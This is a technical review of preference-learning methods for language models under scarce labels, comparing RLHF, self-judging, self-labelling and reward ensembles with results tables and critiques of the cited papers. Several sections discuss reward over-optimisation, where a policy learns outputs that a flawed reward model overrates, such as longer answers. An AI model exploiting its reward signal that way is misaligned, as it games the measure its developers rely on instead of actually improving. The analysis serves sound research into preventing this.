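Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted shape using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, while M explained only 57.1%. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%. Diminishing returns are therefore well supported, but the exact formula is less certain.

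The smallest budgets in Aouad and colleagues' experiments tell us less about scarce labels than they appear to, because each prompt supplied 300 comparisons and each training step used 600. The reward model trained on 600 comparisons was therefore trained on two prompts for one step, which is very different from learning from 600 varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold reward to find the peak of each curve. A developer with few labels has no gold reward to check against and may stop too late.

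### Too weak to help, or good enough to exploit

One way scarce labels can weaken RLHF is by leaving the reward model with near-chance accuracy. Training can still raise the policy's reward score, but a higher score then has little to do with better answers. A stronger KL penalty limits the damage but does not supply the missing preference information, and stopping early only preserves the SFT model.

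Once a reward model has learned something real about preferences, the policy may be able to exploit its errors. The policy improves while it learns to produce outputs the reward model scores correctly, then gets worse as it finds outputs the reward model overrates. Stopping training earlier or scoring outputs more cautiously can preserve much of the gain. More labels help both with this problem and with reward models that have learned too little to guide the policy, but a reward model trained on just over 2,000 labels has probably moved from having learned too little to being exploitable.

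Accuracy on held-out pairs is a good test of whether a reward model is weak, but a poorer test of whether optimisation will exploit its errors. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or amount of training data. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random initialisation and data order. The model with the highest validation loss was not over-optimised, while some with lower losses were. Both results can hold if only large differences in loss matter. Scarce labels also make the accuracy test less reliable. An accuracy of 60% measured on 200 pairs is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way.

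### Making the score more cautious

Coste and colleagues' remedy is to train several reward models and rely less on scores that vary widely between them. Suppose five models score a rambling summary 2.0, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 and 0.2. The average is 1.6, which might still be high enough to train the policy to ramble. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, 0.2. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, which gives 1.35 if the multiple is 0.5.

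The main experiments used about 46,000 labelled prompts, reward models of 44 million parameters and a policy of 1.4 billion. With best-of-n, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Despite the 75% gain, answers chosen by the ensembles beat those chosen by single reward models in only about 58% of comparisons. Under PPO, the two cautious methods prevented over-optimisation with a KL penalty of 0.01, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which also limited the improvement.

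The benefit persisted when Coste and colleagues varied the amount of data. But all five reward models learn from the same pairs. If the preferred summaries in those pairs often end in a question, all five models will probably favor that ending, and their agreement will hide the error. Ensembles also need more memory and computing time, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes estimating uncertainty with only one reward model.

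### Protecting what pretraining taught

Yang, Ding and colleagues address the damage done by the random scoring layer with a generalizable reward model (GRM), which keeps the language model's old output layer alongside the new scoring layer. While the new layer learns to score answers, the old one must still be able to generate the preferred answers. Both depend on the same lower layers, so training cannot easily make those layers detect only what distinguishes the labelled pairs.

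They trained both ordinary reward models and GRMs, once on 400,000 preference pairs and once on 40,000. The table gives judge accuracy in percent. HHH-Alignment, MT-Bench and RewardBench contain prompts and answers unlike those in training.

| Test and size of reward model | Ordinary, 400,000 | Ordinary, 40,000 | GRM, 400,000 | GRM, 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the training source, 2B | 72.1 | 68.8 | 73.2 | 71.5 |
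| HHH-Alignment, 2B | 73.4 | 70.3 | 79.8 | 78.7 |
| MT-Bench human judgements, 2B | 71.2 | 69.1 | 73.4 | 73.0 |
| RewardBench, 2B | 68.2 | 64.5 | 71.5 | 69.5 |
| RewardBench, 7B | 76.3 | 68.2 | 79.5 | 78.3 |

When trained on a tenth of the data, the 7B reward model lost 8.1 points on RewardBench, while its GRM counterpart with a simple linear scoring layer lost 1.2. With the more complex layer that GRM uses by default, the 2B version lost 4.0 points, slightly more than the ordinary 2B reward model. Some scores are also erratic. One 7B variant did better on the reasoning questions after training on 40,000 pairs than on 400,000. GRM's consistent advantage on unfamiliar prompts is therefore more convincing than any single difference.

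GRM's advantage carried over to the policy. With 20,000 pairs labelled by a gold reward model, PPO against ordinary reward models soon lowered the gold reward while the training score climbed, whereas PPO against GRM raised both. But the "limited data" in these experiments was 20,000 or 40,000 pairs, at least ten times as many as in either 2% data set, so the results don't establish that GRM would get a reward model past the 2,000 mark with fewer labels.

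### Getting more from each label

A team with 2,000 labels of its own could start with a reward model trained on other preferences and use the new labels to correct it, rather than start from a random scoring layer. Open data make this practical. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) was trained on 82,000 pairs, most of them from two open data sets, one with 10,000 pairs annotated by people and one with 40,000 pairs covering general questions, science, code and several languages. Starting this way should help most where the new preferences resemble the old ones, but none of the experiments described here measures how many new labels it would save. Any comparison that trains the RLHF reward model from scratch leaves this option out.

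Other methods create artificial training examples. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) creates preference pairs in the language model's internal representation, without generating text. *GFRIEND* (2025) samples chains of reasoning to enlarge the data for a reward model that writes out its judgements, and gives more weight to pairs with a clear difference in quality. The paper claims performance comparable to that of models trained on larger data sets. Neither method adds human judgements, so a misleading pattern in the seed data can spread to the artificial examples.

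Choosing the pairs carefully adds information. Most annotators would prefer the summary that mentions the move to the one that leaves it out, and a reward model that already predicts this preference learns little from another such label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) chooses pairs using a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty, and updates that model after each batch of labels. It evaluates the resulting data by training a separate reward model and a separate DPO policy on them. This is a sensible precaution, because the chosen pairs might help only the model used to choose them.

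The timing of the labels matters too. Gao and colleagues calculate that replacing the reward model k times during training, each time using fresh labels on the policy's current answers, would raise the final gold reward by β·d·log k. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first. That may not hold if a team has to divide 2,000 labels among four rounds, although the team can reuse labels from earlier rounds.

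### Planning for the worst plausible reward model

Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, combines the choice of pairs with a cautious score. The method, PbPO, keeps in play every reward function that explains the collected labels nearly as well as the best one does. This collection is called a confidence set. The policy then maximises

the minimum, over all r in the confidence set, of [ average r for the new policy − average r for the previous policy ]

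When labels are few, one plausible reward function may reward summaries for ending in a question while another ignores endings. A policy that improves only by adding questions gains nothing under the second function, so its guaranteed gain is zero. A policy that starts mentioning the move gains under both. As labels accumulate, fewer functions remain plausible and the policy can safely attempt more. To speed this up, PbPO trains a second policy to produce answers that differ from the current ones in ways the existing labels do not cover, then requests labels for pairs of current and new answers.

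Searching through every plausible reward function is impossible for a large network, so the practical version trains one reward model to fit the labels while making the new policy's advantage look as small as possible. Training alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy. The scoring layer sits on a frozen language model, which protects the pretrained representation but causes the loss of flexibility that Yang, Ding and colleagues measured.

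Jia ran 300 rounds with 32 pairs each, about 9,600 labels in all, starting from LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2-7B. On LLaMA2, PbPO with a reward model that scores whole answers reached an average accuracy of 57.1% on five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, compared with 49.9% for online PPO and 50.8% for online DPO. After 100 rounds, or about 3,200 labels, it had reached 52.7%. On Qwen2, PbPO reached 69.0% after 100 rounds and 71.8% after 300, compared with 67.6% for online PPO after 300. The results were much worse when Jia removed the worst-case objective and trained the reward model in the ordinary way.

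These are the most encouraging figures for RLHF at a budget close to that of the 2% runs, but the labels came from GPT-4, a far stronger model than the ones being trained. The benchmarks also have correct answers, so they do not measure whether people would prefer the new policy's summaries or advice. Jia's theoretical guarantee offers little reassurance at this scale, because the number of labels it requires grows with the square of the number of features the reward model uses. LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 features in its final layer, and 4,096 squared is almost 17 million.

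## Does self-judging outperform RLHF with 2% of the labels?

In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, OSP scored higher than RLHF on both tasks, with all of the labels and with 2% of them. But summarization was the only task where its lead clearly grew as labels became scarce, so the evidence that OSP is more robust to scarcity comes mainly from that task.

### The tasks and the scorers

The main runs train TinyLlama on two data sets: Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the model writes an assistant's next turn in a conversation, and OpenAI's TL;DR, where it summarises a Reddit post. Each method ran four times with different random seeds.

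With the full data, the methods start from a model fine-tuned on all the preferred answers. In the 2% runs, the SFT model learned from only 1,525 preferred replies or 1,850 preferred summaries, so OSP and RLHF started from equally weak models. The same small data set supplied the labels for OSP's judge and RLHF's reward model.

Stanford NLP's three-billion-parameter *SteamSHP-XL* scored the dialogue replies by estimating the probability that people would find each one more helpful than a blank reply. A reward model built on the six-billion-parameter GPT-J scored the summaries. *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) describes training what appears to be the same model on 92,534 human comparisons, 2% of which is about 1,850. Both scorers learned from the kind of labels withheld from the 2% runs, so they can measure how well a policy recovers those preferences, but they also inherit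 any bias in the labels. A third measure, ROUGE, counts the overlap in wording between a summary and one written by a person.

The table gives averages over the four seeds, with standard deviations.

| Method | Labels | Dialogue score | Summary score | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 100% | 0.919 ± 0.001 | 1.93 ± 0.01 | 0.271 ± 0.004 |
| DPO | 100% | 0.896 ± 0.041 | 2.24 ± 0.09 | 0.273 ± 0.007 |
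| IPO | 100% | 0.925 ± 0.004 | 2.44 ± 0.03 | 0.290 ± 0.012 |
| RLHF | 100% | 0.932 ± 0.007 | 2.78 ± 0.11 | 0.210 ± 0.003 |
| OSP | 100% | 0.958 ± 0.006 | 2.97 ± 0.06 | 0.275 ± 0.007 |
| RLHF | 2% | 0.924 ± 0.005 | 1.82 ± 0.50 | 0.209 ± 0.029 |
| OSP | 2% | 0.955 ± 0.002 | 3.01 ± 0.19 | 0.257 ± 0.012 |

### Reading the scores

The dialogue scores are compressed into a narrow range. Stanford NLP warns that these probabilities almost always lie between 0.8 and 1.0, because nearly any reply beats a blank one. Converting them to log-odds removes this compression. With full data, RLHF's 0.932 becomes 2.62 and OSP's 0.958 becomes 3.13. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap of 0.51 means OSP's reply would win about 62% of comparisons with RLHF's. The summary scores need no conversion because the reward model learned them through the same formula. Their gap of 0.19 corresponds to a win rate of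 only 55%. These win rates are rough because they come from scores averaged over many prompts, but they allow the two tasks to be compared.

With 2% of the labels, OSP's implied win rate is 64% on dialogue and 77% on summaries. The two-point rise on dialogue is too small to distinguish from variation between seeds. The 22-point rise on summaries comes almost entirely from a drop in RLHF's score, from 2.78 to 1.82, while OSP's rose only from 2.97 to 3.01. RLHF's standard deviation also increased from 0.11 to 0.50, so some of its four runs probably scored above the full-data SFT model's 1.93 and others far below it.

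On ROUGE, by contrast, RLHF scored the same with 2% of the labels as with all of them, while OSP's score fell slightly. That is weak evidence against OSP, because a good summary need not resemble the one in the data set. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial on the same summarisation task, makes this point and also shows lower ROUGE scores after PPO than before it. Havrilla and colleagues found the SFT model only slightly ahead of the PPO model, but in the table RLHF's ROUGE score is more than a fifth below SFT's, even with full data. The RLHF policy seems to have moved unusually far from the human summaries.

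Zhai and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare the full-data models. For each pair of methods, they drew 50 test prompts and showed GPT-4 the two answers in both orders, for 100 verdicts. OSP's summaries won 74 of the 100 against IPO's, compared with the 63% that the summary scores imply. Since each prompt supplied two verdicts, the margin of error is roughly nine to twelve points. They report no GPT-4 comparison for the 2% models, so the result on scarce labels depends on the automatic scorers alone.

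### Does accuracy explain the gap?

Zhai and colleagues also measured how often the judge and the reward model agreed with annotators after training on different shares of the data. The figures are percentages, and chance is 50.

| Share of labels | Judge, dialogue | Reward model, dialogue | Judge, summaries | Reward model, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 41 | 52 | 44 |
| 2% | 57 | 53 | 62 | 57 |
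| 10% | 61 | 56 | 67 | 60 |
| 50% | 66 | 62 | 71 | 65 |
| 100% | 70 | 62 | 71 | 70 |

The judge was more accurate than the reward model at every size. On dialogue, it did about as well with 2% of the labels as the reward model did with 10%, and with 10% as the reward model did with 50%. This is good evidence that a judge which answers in words needs fewer labels than a new scoring layer. The top row is not part of this evidence, because an untrained scoring layer gives arbitrary scores.

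The evidence that a more accurate judge produces a better policy is weaker. Zhai and colleagues attribute RLHF's failure on summaries to the accuracy of the reward model trained on 2% of the labels, which they put at "only 53%". But their table gives 57% for summaries and 53% for dialogue, and their appendix repeats 53% as the dialogue figure, so they probably quoted the wrong column. The correct figure undermines their explanation, because a judge with 57% accuracy was good enough for OSP on dialogue, and RLHF barely lost ground on dialogue even though its reward model was less accurate there than on summaries.

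OSP's scores don't follow the judge's accuracy either. On summaries, accuracy fell from 71% to 62%, but the policy's score did not fall. On dialogue, accuracy fell by 13 points and the score by 0.003. Perhaps 57% accuracy is enough if there are plenty of comparisons. Or most of the improvement may come from preferences, such as one for fuller answers, that the judge has regardless of the number of labels and that the scorers happen to share.

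### How a judge that is often wrong can still teach

Suppose that a judge is right with probability a on every pair, and that its mistakes are independent. Count a correct verdict as +1 and a wrong one as −1. The average is then

a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

The average signal is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin toss. It is 0.24 for a judge that is 62% accurate and 0.14 for one that is 57% accurate.

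Suppose a judge with 62% accuracy compares 1,000 pairs of summaries of posts like the one about the flatmate. In each pair, one summary states the writer's actual question and the other omits it. The judge prefers the better summary about 620 times and the worse one about 380 times, a net of 240 in favour of stating the question. Chance typically shifts that net by about 31 either way, so the policy will almost certainly learn to state the question. With only ten pairs, the expected net is 2.4 and chance typically shifts it by about 3, so the policy could easily learn to omit the question.

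A weak judge can therefore make up for its mistakes with more pairs. At 57%, it needs about three times as many as at 62% to be equally reliable. Self-judging can supply them, since seven answers to a prompt yield three pairs, and one pass over 1,850 prompts yields 5,550. But the mistakes cancel only if many pairs reflect the same preference. The model can learn to state the question, which matters in thousands of posts, but not a preference that applies to only a handful.

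The same factor appears in methods for learning from unreliable labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes that each label has a known probability ε of being reversed, although its authors tune that rate by cross-validation in practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss for a label that prefers C to D:

[ (1 − ε) · loss(C over D) − ε · loss(D over C) ] / (1 − 2ε)

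The denominator is 2a − 1, because ε is 1 − a. With ε at 0.38, each label has a weight of 2.6 for its stated preference and 1.6 against it. The average is correct, but each label causes larger swings in training. At ε = 0.5, the denominator is zero and nothing can be learned from the labels. The guide puts most human annotation noise between 5% and 20%, whereas OSP's judges in the 2% runs disagreed with the annotators on 38% and 43% of pairs.

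OSP makes no such correction. If random mistakes reversed 38% of verdicts, a pair with a true preference strength of 0.90 would appear to have a strength of

0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.10 = 0.596

Training would still move the policy towards the better answer, but the target would be a weaker preference than people have. A lower β can compensate for this.

More labels do not correct a judge's systematic mistakes. Suppose the judge is biased towards longer summaries, so it is right 90% of the time when the longer summary is better and 34% of the time when the shorter one is. If both cases are equally common, its accuracy is still 62% and its average signal is still 0.24, but the signal is 0.80 in the first case and −0.32 in the second. Where the shorter summary is better, training teaches the policy to write the longer one, and adding more pairs makes this error more certain. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted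 Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) accounts for such cases by letting the probability of a reversed label depend on the pair and on which answer is actually better.

Simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) suggest that robust DPO, which corrects for random labeling mistakes, helps less when the mistakes follow a pattern. Its relative error was 0.23 lower than ordinary DPO's when labels were reversed at random, but 0.11 lower when the reversals depended on features of the answers. The benefit may have shrunk partly because ordinary DPO had less error to begin with in the second case. The experimenters tuned every method on clean validation labels, which a team with few labels may not be able to spare.

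Some patterns of judging error are fairly harmless. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) considers a judge that errs more often when two answers are hard to tell apart, and extends its guarantee for random errors to that case. These mistakes also do little harm, since the two answers are nearly equal in quality.

Accuracy on held-out pairs can understate how good a judge is, because the annotators' labels contain mistakes too. If labels matched the majority view 80% of the time, and the annotators' mistakes were independent of the judge's, a judge that agreed with 62% of labels would agree with the majority on 70% of pairs. Its signal would be 0.40, not 0.24. Stanford NLP reports that the dialogue scorer itself agrees with only 73% of the human labels in Anthropic's data, slightly more than the 70% for OSP's full-data judge.

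So a judge with 62% accuracy can train a model well or make some of its answers steadily worse, depending on which pairs it misjudges. On this, Zhai and colleagues report only that their judge tends to favour longer answers. It would be easy to learn more by measuring accuracy separately on pairs where annotators chose the longer answer and pairs where they chose the shorter one.

This arithmetic doesn't favour self-judging over an equally accurate reward model, but errors may affect training differently in the two methods. PPO's updates depend on the size of each score, so a few greatly overrated summaries can dominate an update. In OSP, the weight on a pair cannot exceed 1, however wrong the judge is. Havrilla and colleagues found that rescaling rewards by their running standard deviation significantly improved PPO. That result is consistent with this explanation, but no experiment in the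 OSP paper tests the explanation.

### Weak points in the comparison

The 2% results include no score for the SFT model that both methods started from. RLHF scored 1.82, below the 1.93 of the SFT model trained on all the demonstrations, but the model trained on 2% of them may have scored 1.9, in which case RLHF did slight harm, or 1.4, in which case it helped a good deal. Zhai and colleagues therefore haven't shown that RLHF was ineffective, as they claim, although OSP's lead stands because both methods started from the same model. The 2% results also omit offline DPO and IPO. IPO trained directly on the 1,850 pairs would have been an easy and useful comparison.

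Zhai and colleagues raised OSP's β and set K to 9 for the dialogue run with 2% of the labels. They give RLHF's KL coefficient as 0.05 but mention no matching adjustment for RLHF. This weakens the dialogue result, since some of OSP's resilience there may come from the new settings. It doesn't affect the summary result, because OSP's settings stayed the same for that task.

The RLHF baseline may also have been poorly tuned. Havrilla and colleagues recommend batches of at least 128 samples for PPO because smaller ones make results vary more between runs. Zhai and colleagues list a batch size of 16. If that number counts prompts, each OSP update on summaries drew on 112 answers, while PPO in its usual form would have used 16. The same baseline reached 2.78 with full data, so small batches alone can't explain its collapse. But they could have worsened the effect of a weak reward model, and the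 standard deviation of 0.50 fits that explanation.

A more serious problem is that OSP differs from RLHF in more than its judge. It also has a different loss, more answers per prompt and its own way of pairing them. Two more runs would separate the judge's effect from that of the rest of the method. One would train a policy with PPO, using the OSP judge's probability that an answer beats a blank one as the reward. The other would keep OSP's loss and pairing but take the preference strengths from RLHF's reward model. If OSP still did well with the reward model's preference strengths, its advantage on summaries would have little to do with self-judging.

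The description doesn't make clear whether the judge's position-swapped training examples reverse the same pairs or use new ones. If they reverse the same pairs, the summary judge was trained on about 925 different comparisons, while the reward model may have been trained on 1,850. The uncertainty doesn't count against OSP, because its judge had no more comparisons than the reward model.

In the paper's printed examples, a user asks whether uuz, a Mongolian dish, is slow-cooked mutton, but the answers attributed to RLHF, DPO and IPO all discuss how to grow patchouli, a plant used in perfume. If GPT-4 had judged those answers, OSP would have won because the others were off topic. But GPT-4's printed verdicts describe different text. In the comparison with RLHF, for example, the verdict is that both answers confirm the dish is mutton. Most likely, GPT-4 saw the right answers and someone pasted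 the wrong ones into the paper. If so, the win rates are unaffected, but the examples can't illustrate how the methods differ, even though Zhai and colleagues cite one of them as evidence that DPO's answers are verbose and repetitive. The mix-up could affect the 2% scores only if the automatic scorers used the same files.

No people rated the answers. Zhai and colleagues say that OSP's outputs grew longer, but they give no lengths and do not adjust the scores for length. In the uuz example, GPT-4 rated OSP's paragraph above the SFT model's "I think that's right" for being more detailed, although the paragraph lacks the recipe the user asked for. Human ratings of the summaries would have helped separate length from quality. Havrilla and colleagues collected such ratings on the same task. Their annotators preferred PPO summaries to the SFT model's more than 70% of the time for the 6- and 20-billion-parameter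 models. They also often preferred an offline method's shorter summaries to the SFT model's longer ones, because the shorter ones covered the key points better.

### Later tests

A brief search found no replications of OSP. It also found no experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026 that compares a policy trained by self-judging with one trained by RLHF on the same small set of labels. The nearest studies test judges or reward models.

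*IPO* (2025), which is unrelated to identity preference optimisation, compares a model's own preference judgements with the five-point scores that Yuan and colleagues used. The preference judgements were better across the categories of RewardBench, by the widest margin for small models, which often gave both answers the same score. This supports comparing answers directly, as OSP does, when the judge is as small as TinyLlama. Results on code and mathematics varied widely between models, apparently depending on their training data.

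*S2J* (2025) trains a judge from Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 examples, which is 18% to 50% of the number in earlier work but more than ten times the number in either 2% run. It reports the best average among the compared models on four reward-model benchmarks. The paper describes the process as self-evolving because no stronger model supplies the judgements, but training also uses a separate eight-billion-parameter reward model.

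*GFRIEND* is still an RLHF method, but its components are closer to OSP's. Its generative reward model learns from several levels of preference instead of yes-or-no labels, and the levels depend on how well the language model predicts the text. It would be harder for OSP to outperform RLHF with this kind of reward model than RLHF with a new scoring layer trained on 1,850 labels.

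## How far can a small set of labels be stretched?

OSP's lead over RLHF with 2% of the labels depends on a judge that answers in words. Other methods also start from a small set of labels and let a model label the rest, but they judge in different ways. *Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents SPA, which takes its judgements from the policy's implicit reward. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents DICE, which uses the same kind of judge and mixes old labelled pairs in with the new ones. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024), a reward model labels data for its own training, and ordinary RLHF follows. Semi-supervised preference optimisation (SSPO), by Lee and colleagues, labels answers that already exist, so the model writes none of its own.

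The table gives one main result for each. The percentages are length-corrected win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, except in the self-evolved reward learning row, which gives judge accuracy. Results in different rows are not comparable because the starting models differ.

| Method | Judge | Labels | Baseline | Method's result | Baseline's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | Implicit reward | 2,000 pairs | DPO on the same pairs | 15.4% | 9.0% |
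| Self-evolved reward learning | Reward model | 15% of the reward model's data | Reward model trained on all of that data | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| DICE | Implicit reward with a length penalty | About 60,000 pairs | More DPO on stored pairs | 20.7% | 13.4% |
| SSPO | Average log-probability against a threshold | 611 pairs | Best rival method with 6,113 pairs | 26.7% | 19.1% |

### The policy as its own judge

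Training a model with DPO also produces a judge, because the model's implicit reward can score any answer to any prompt, including prompts that nobody has labelled.

SPA starts from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. It first runs DPO for three passes over 2,000 seed pairs, 3.3% of the UltraFeedback data set. In the next round, the resulting policy writes two answers to each of 8,000 new prompts. SPA labels the answer with the higher implicit reward as the winner and trains the policy on the new pairs with DPO. The updated policy then writes and judges answers to 20,000 further prompts and, after another update, to 30,000 more. By the end, the model has labelled 58,000 pairs, or 29 for every seed pair.

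OSP trains towards the preference strength its judge assigns, whereas SPA records only which answer won, even if the implicit preference strength is just 0.574. SPA's labels are therefore no more detailed than those in an ordinary preference data set, even though the judge's confidence is available.

SPA uses two reference models. It judges answers by comparing the current policy with the original SFT model, so its judgments reflect everything learned since supervised fine-tuning. When it trains on those judgments, it measures change from the policy at the start of the round. No new information about preferences enters after the seed data. Later rounds apply what the policy has already learned to new prompts and push its probabilities further in the same direction.

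### Softening doubtful labels

Some of the model's labels will be wrong, so SPA trains less firmly on the 10% of pairs in which the policy is least confident. For these it uses the loss

loss = −[ 0.9 log p̂ + 0.1 log(1 − p̂) ]

where p̂ is the policy's implicit preference strength for the labelled winner. This is OSP's loss with a judged strength of 0.9. The other 90% of pairs keep the ordinary DPO loss. Since p̂ starts each round at 0.5 for every pair, SPA waits until a fifth of the training steps have passed before it softens any labels.

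There is an obvious weakness in this check. The policy in training descends directly from the model that assigned the labels, so it will tend to be confident about the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues try to make the check more independent by imitating a policy that has gone further in its training. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token before turning these scores into probabilities. SPA combines the logits of the two models:

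extrapolated logit = (1 + λ) · policy's logit − λ · reference model's logit

In the three rounds, λ is ½, ¼ and ⅛. If the policy gives a token a logit of 2.0 and the reference model gives it 1.0, the extrapolated logit in the first round is 2.5. The extrapolated logits approximate those of a policy trained with a weaker KL penalty. Calculating them adds almost no computation, since DPO already requires both sets of logits.

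It is doubtful that this achieves much independence. If extrapolation multiplied every gap between winner and loser by 1.5, the pairs would stay in the same order and SPA would soften the labels of the same 10%. Any difference in which pairs are selected must come from rescaling each token's probabilities to add up to one, which has little effect while the policy remains close to its reference.

The ablation results fit this doubt. Without softening, SPA reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.4%. Softening raised it to 14.7%, and adding extrapolation raised it to 15.4%. On MT-Bench, the version without extrapolation scored highest, at 7.09 out of ten, compared with 6.94 for the full method. Labelling new answers accounts for 5.4 of the 6.4 percentage points in win rate that SPA gained over DPO on the seed data, although Kim and colleagues call the refinement crucial.

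### What 2,000 labels achieved

AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model on 805 prompts. The length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if answer length had no effect on the verdict. It was 7.58% for the SFT model, 9.03% after DPO on the seed pairs, and 15.39% after three rounds of SPA. The uncorrected win rate rose from 4.72% to 7.68% and then to 21.13%.

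Zephyr-7B-β, built from the same pretrained Mistral and the same fine-tuning data, was trained on all of the UltraFeedback labels. It scored 11.75%, or 10.03% without the length correction. SPA did better with a thirtieth of the labels, but it trained on fresh answers while Zephyr trained offline on stored ones, so the number of labels was not the only difference between them. Additional labels also improved offline DPO only slightly, as the results for smaller data sets show. The table gives length-controlled win rates in percent, with SPA stopped after two rounds.

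| Seed labels | DPO | SPA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (about 500) | 7.85 | 10.36 | 2.5 |
| 1.7% (about 1,000) | 7.68 | 12.36 | 4.7 |
| 3.3% (2,000) | 9.03 | 16.23 | 7.2 |
| 10% (about 6,000) | 11.37 | 18.52 | 7.2 |

On this benchmark, offline DPO with 6,000 labels scored within half a point of Zephyr. Self-labelling and fresh answers together let SPA outscore both with about 1,000 labels.

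In the same table, self-labelling helped least where labels were scarcest, which counts against the idea that it compensates for scarcity. With 500 labels, DPO barely improved on the SFT model, and a model that has learned so little from the labels can add little by judging its own outputs. When the labels were cut from 6,000 to 500, SPA's score fell by 8.2 points and DPO's by 3.5, though DPO had less room to fall because its score with 6,000 labels was already close to the SFT model's. SPA scored higher than DPO at every size, but it was not more robust if robustness means that quality falls less as labels are removed.

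The choice of seed pairs made some difference. Three random draws of 2,000 pairs gave length-controlled win rates of 16.2%, 13.8% and 16.4% after two rounds, a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The one-point gain from softening labels is smaller than this spread. Win rates without the length correction varied much less, between 19.7% and 20.1%.

Results on other models were weaker. Compared with DPO on the same share of labels, SPA raised the length-controlled win rate from 7.0% to 9.1% for Phi-2, from 24.2% to 25.0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 27.7% to 28.8% for Phi-3-14B. The Llama and Phi-3 models had already received extensive post-training, which may have left less to gain. For Llama, the win rate without length control rose from 25.4% to 34.8%, so most of that gain seems to reflect GPT-4's preference for longer answers. Kim and colleagues also stopped training Phi-2 after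 one round because later rounds brought no evident improvement, so the evaluator's scores helped determine which version they reported.

Mistral's answers grew longer too, from an average of 901 characters for the SFT model to 1,802 after DPO on the seed data and 2,749 after two rounds of SPA. They grew even though Kim and colleagues cut training answers off at 300 tokens to limit the effect. The cutoff may even have contributed, because the model can't learn how to finish an answer from one that breaks off. Subtracting a length penalty from the judge's scores reduced the average to 2,448 characters and lowered the length-controlled win rate from 16.2% to 14.5%. The improvement was also uneven across subjects, as coding scores on MT-Bench hardly changed and mathematics scores fell.

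Lee and colleagues later ran SPA as a baseline for SSPO, starting from a different Mistral model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. SPA reached 18.2% and DPO 17.0% with 611 labels, and 19.1% and 18.0% with 6,113 labels. SPA's advantage was about one point, compared with the seven Kim and colleagues found, which suggests that the size of its gain depends heavily on the starting model or the training settings.

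### Is the implicit reward a better judge?

Kim and colleagues replaced SPA's judge with two alternatives while keeping the iterative training. One was PairRM, a reward model trained on roughly 500,000 preference pairs, including pairs from UltraFeedback. The other was a prompted judge much like OSP's, which they fine-tuned on the seed pairs. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate was 11.9% with PairRM and 9.3% with the prompted judge, compared with 15.4% for SPA. This is the closest available comparison between the two kinds of self-judging, and SPA's implicit reward did better. It doesn't test OSP, because DPO trained the policy on yes-or-no labels without using the judge's preference strengths.

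In a more controlled experiment, every run started from the same policy, which had a length-controlled win rate of 10.57% and an uncorrected win rate of 11.89%. Each run then trained for one round on unsoftened labels from a single judge.

| Judge | Length-controlled (%) | Uncorrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward, relative to the SFT model | 15.08 | 19.56 |
| Implicit reward, relative to the previous round's policy | 13.73 | 17.66 |
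| PairRM | 13.57 | 13.72 |
| The policy's probability alone | 12.83 | 12.35 |

The bottom row shows that the policy improved by more than two points when the judge merely picked the answer to which the policy assigned the higher probability. That is half the length-controlled gain with SPA's judge. SPA's judge leads PairRM by only 1.5 points after the correction for length, about as much as scores varied between draws of seed data. The lead was larger over several rounds, and Kim and colleagues attribute this to PairRM being fixed. As the policy changes, its answers look less and less like those PairRM was trained on, whereas the implicit reward changes with the policy.

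Chen and colleagues tested the judge more directly by comparing its preferences with GPT-4o's on 500 pairs of answers written by Zephyr-7B-β. Zephyr's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of the pairs. A separate reward model, built from the same SFT model and trained on the same 60,000 labels, agreed on 62.4%, and one trained on 555,000 labels agreed on 65.6%. With 500 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about four percentage points.

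The choice of test pairs probably made the implicit reward look better than it is. DICE samples sixteen answers to a prompt and keeps those with the highest and lowest implicit reward, after a correction for length. The test pairs came from this collection, so the implicit reward could separate most of them easily, but they were not selected to be easy for the reward models. A fairer test would draw two of the sixteen answers at random.

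Keeping the extremes also exaggerates the judge's biases. In DICE's first round, winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than losers. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty proportional to an answer's length:

corrected reward = implicit reward − α · length

The weight of the length penalty, α, is chosen so that preferred and rejected answers have nearly the same average length. Without the penalty, a round of training on new pairs alone raised Zephyr's length-controlled win rate only from 12.7% to 13.3%. With it, the rate reached 18.9%, but doubling the penalty lowered the rate to 14.4%. SPA made large gains without such a penalty, perhaps because it compares only two answers and cuts both at 300 tokens, which leaves less room to select for length.

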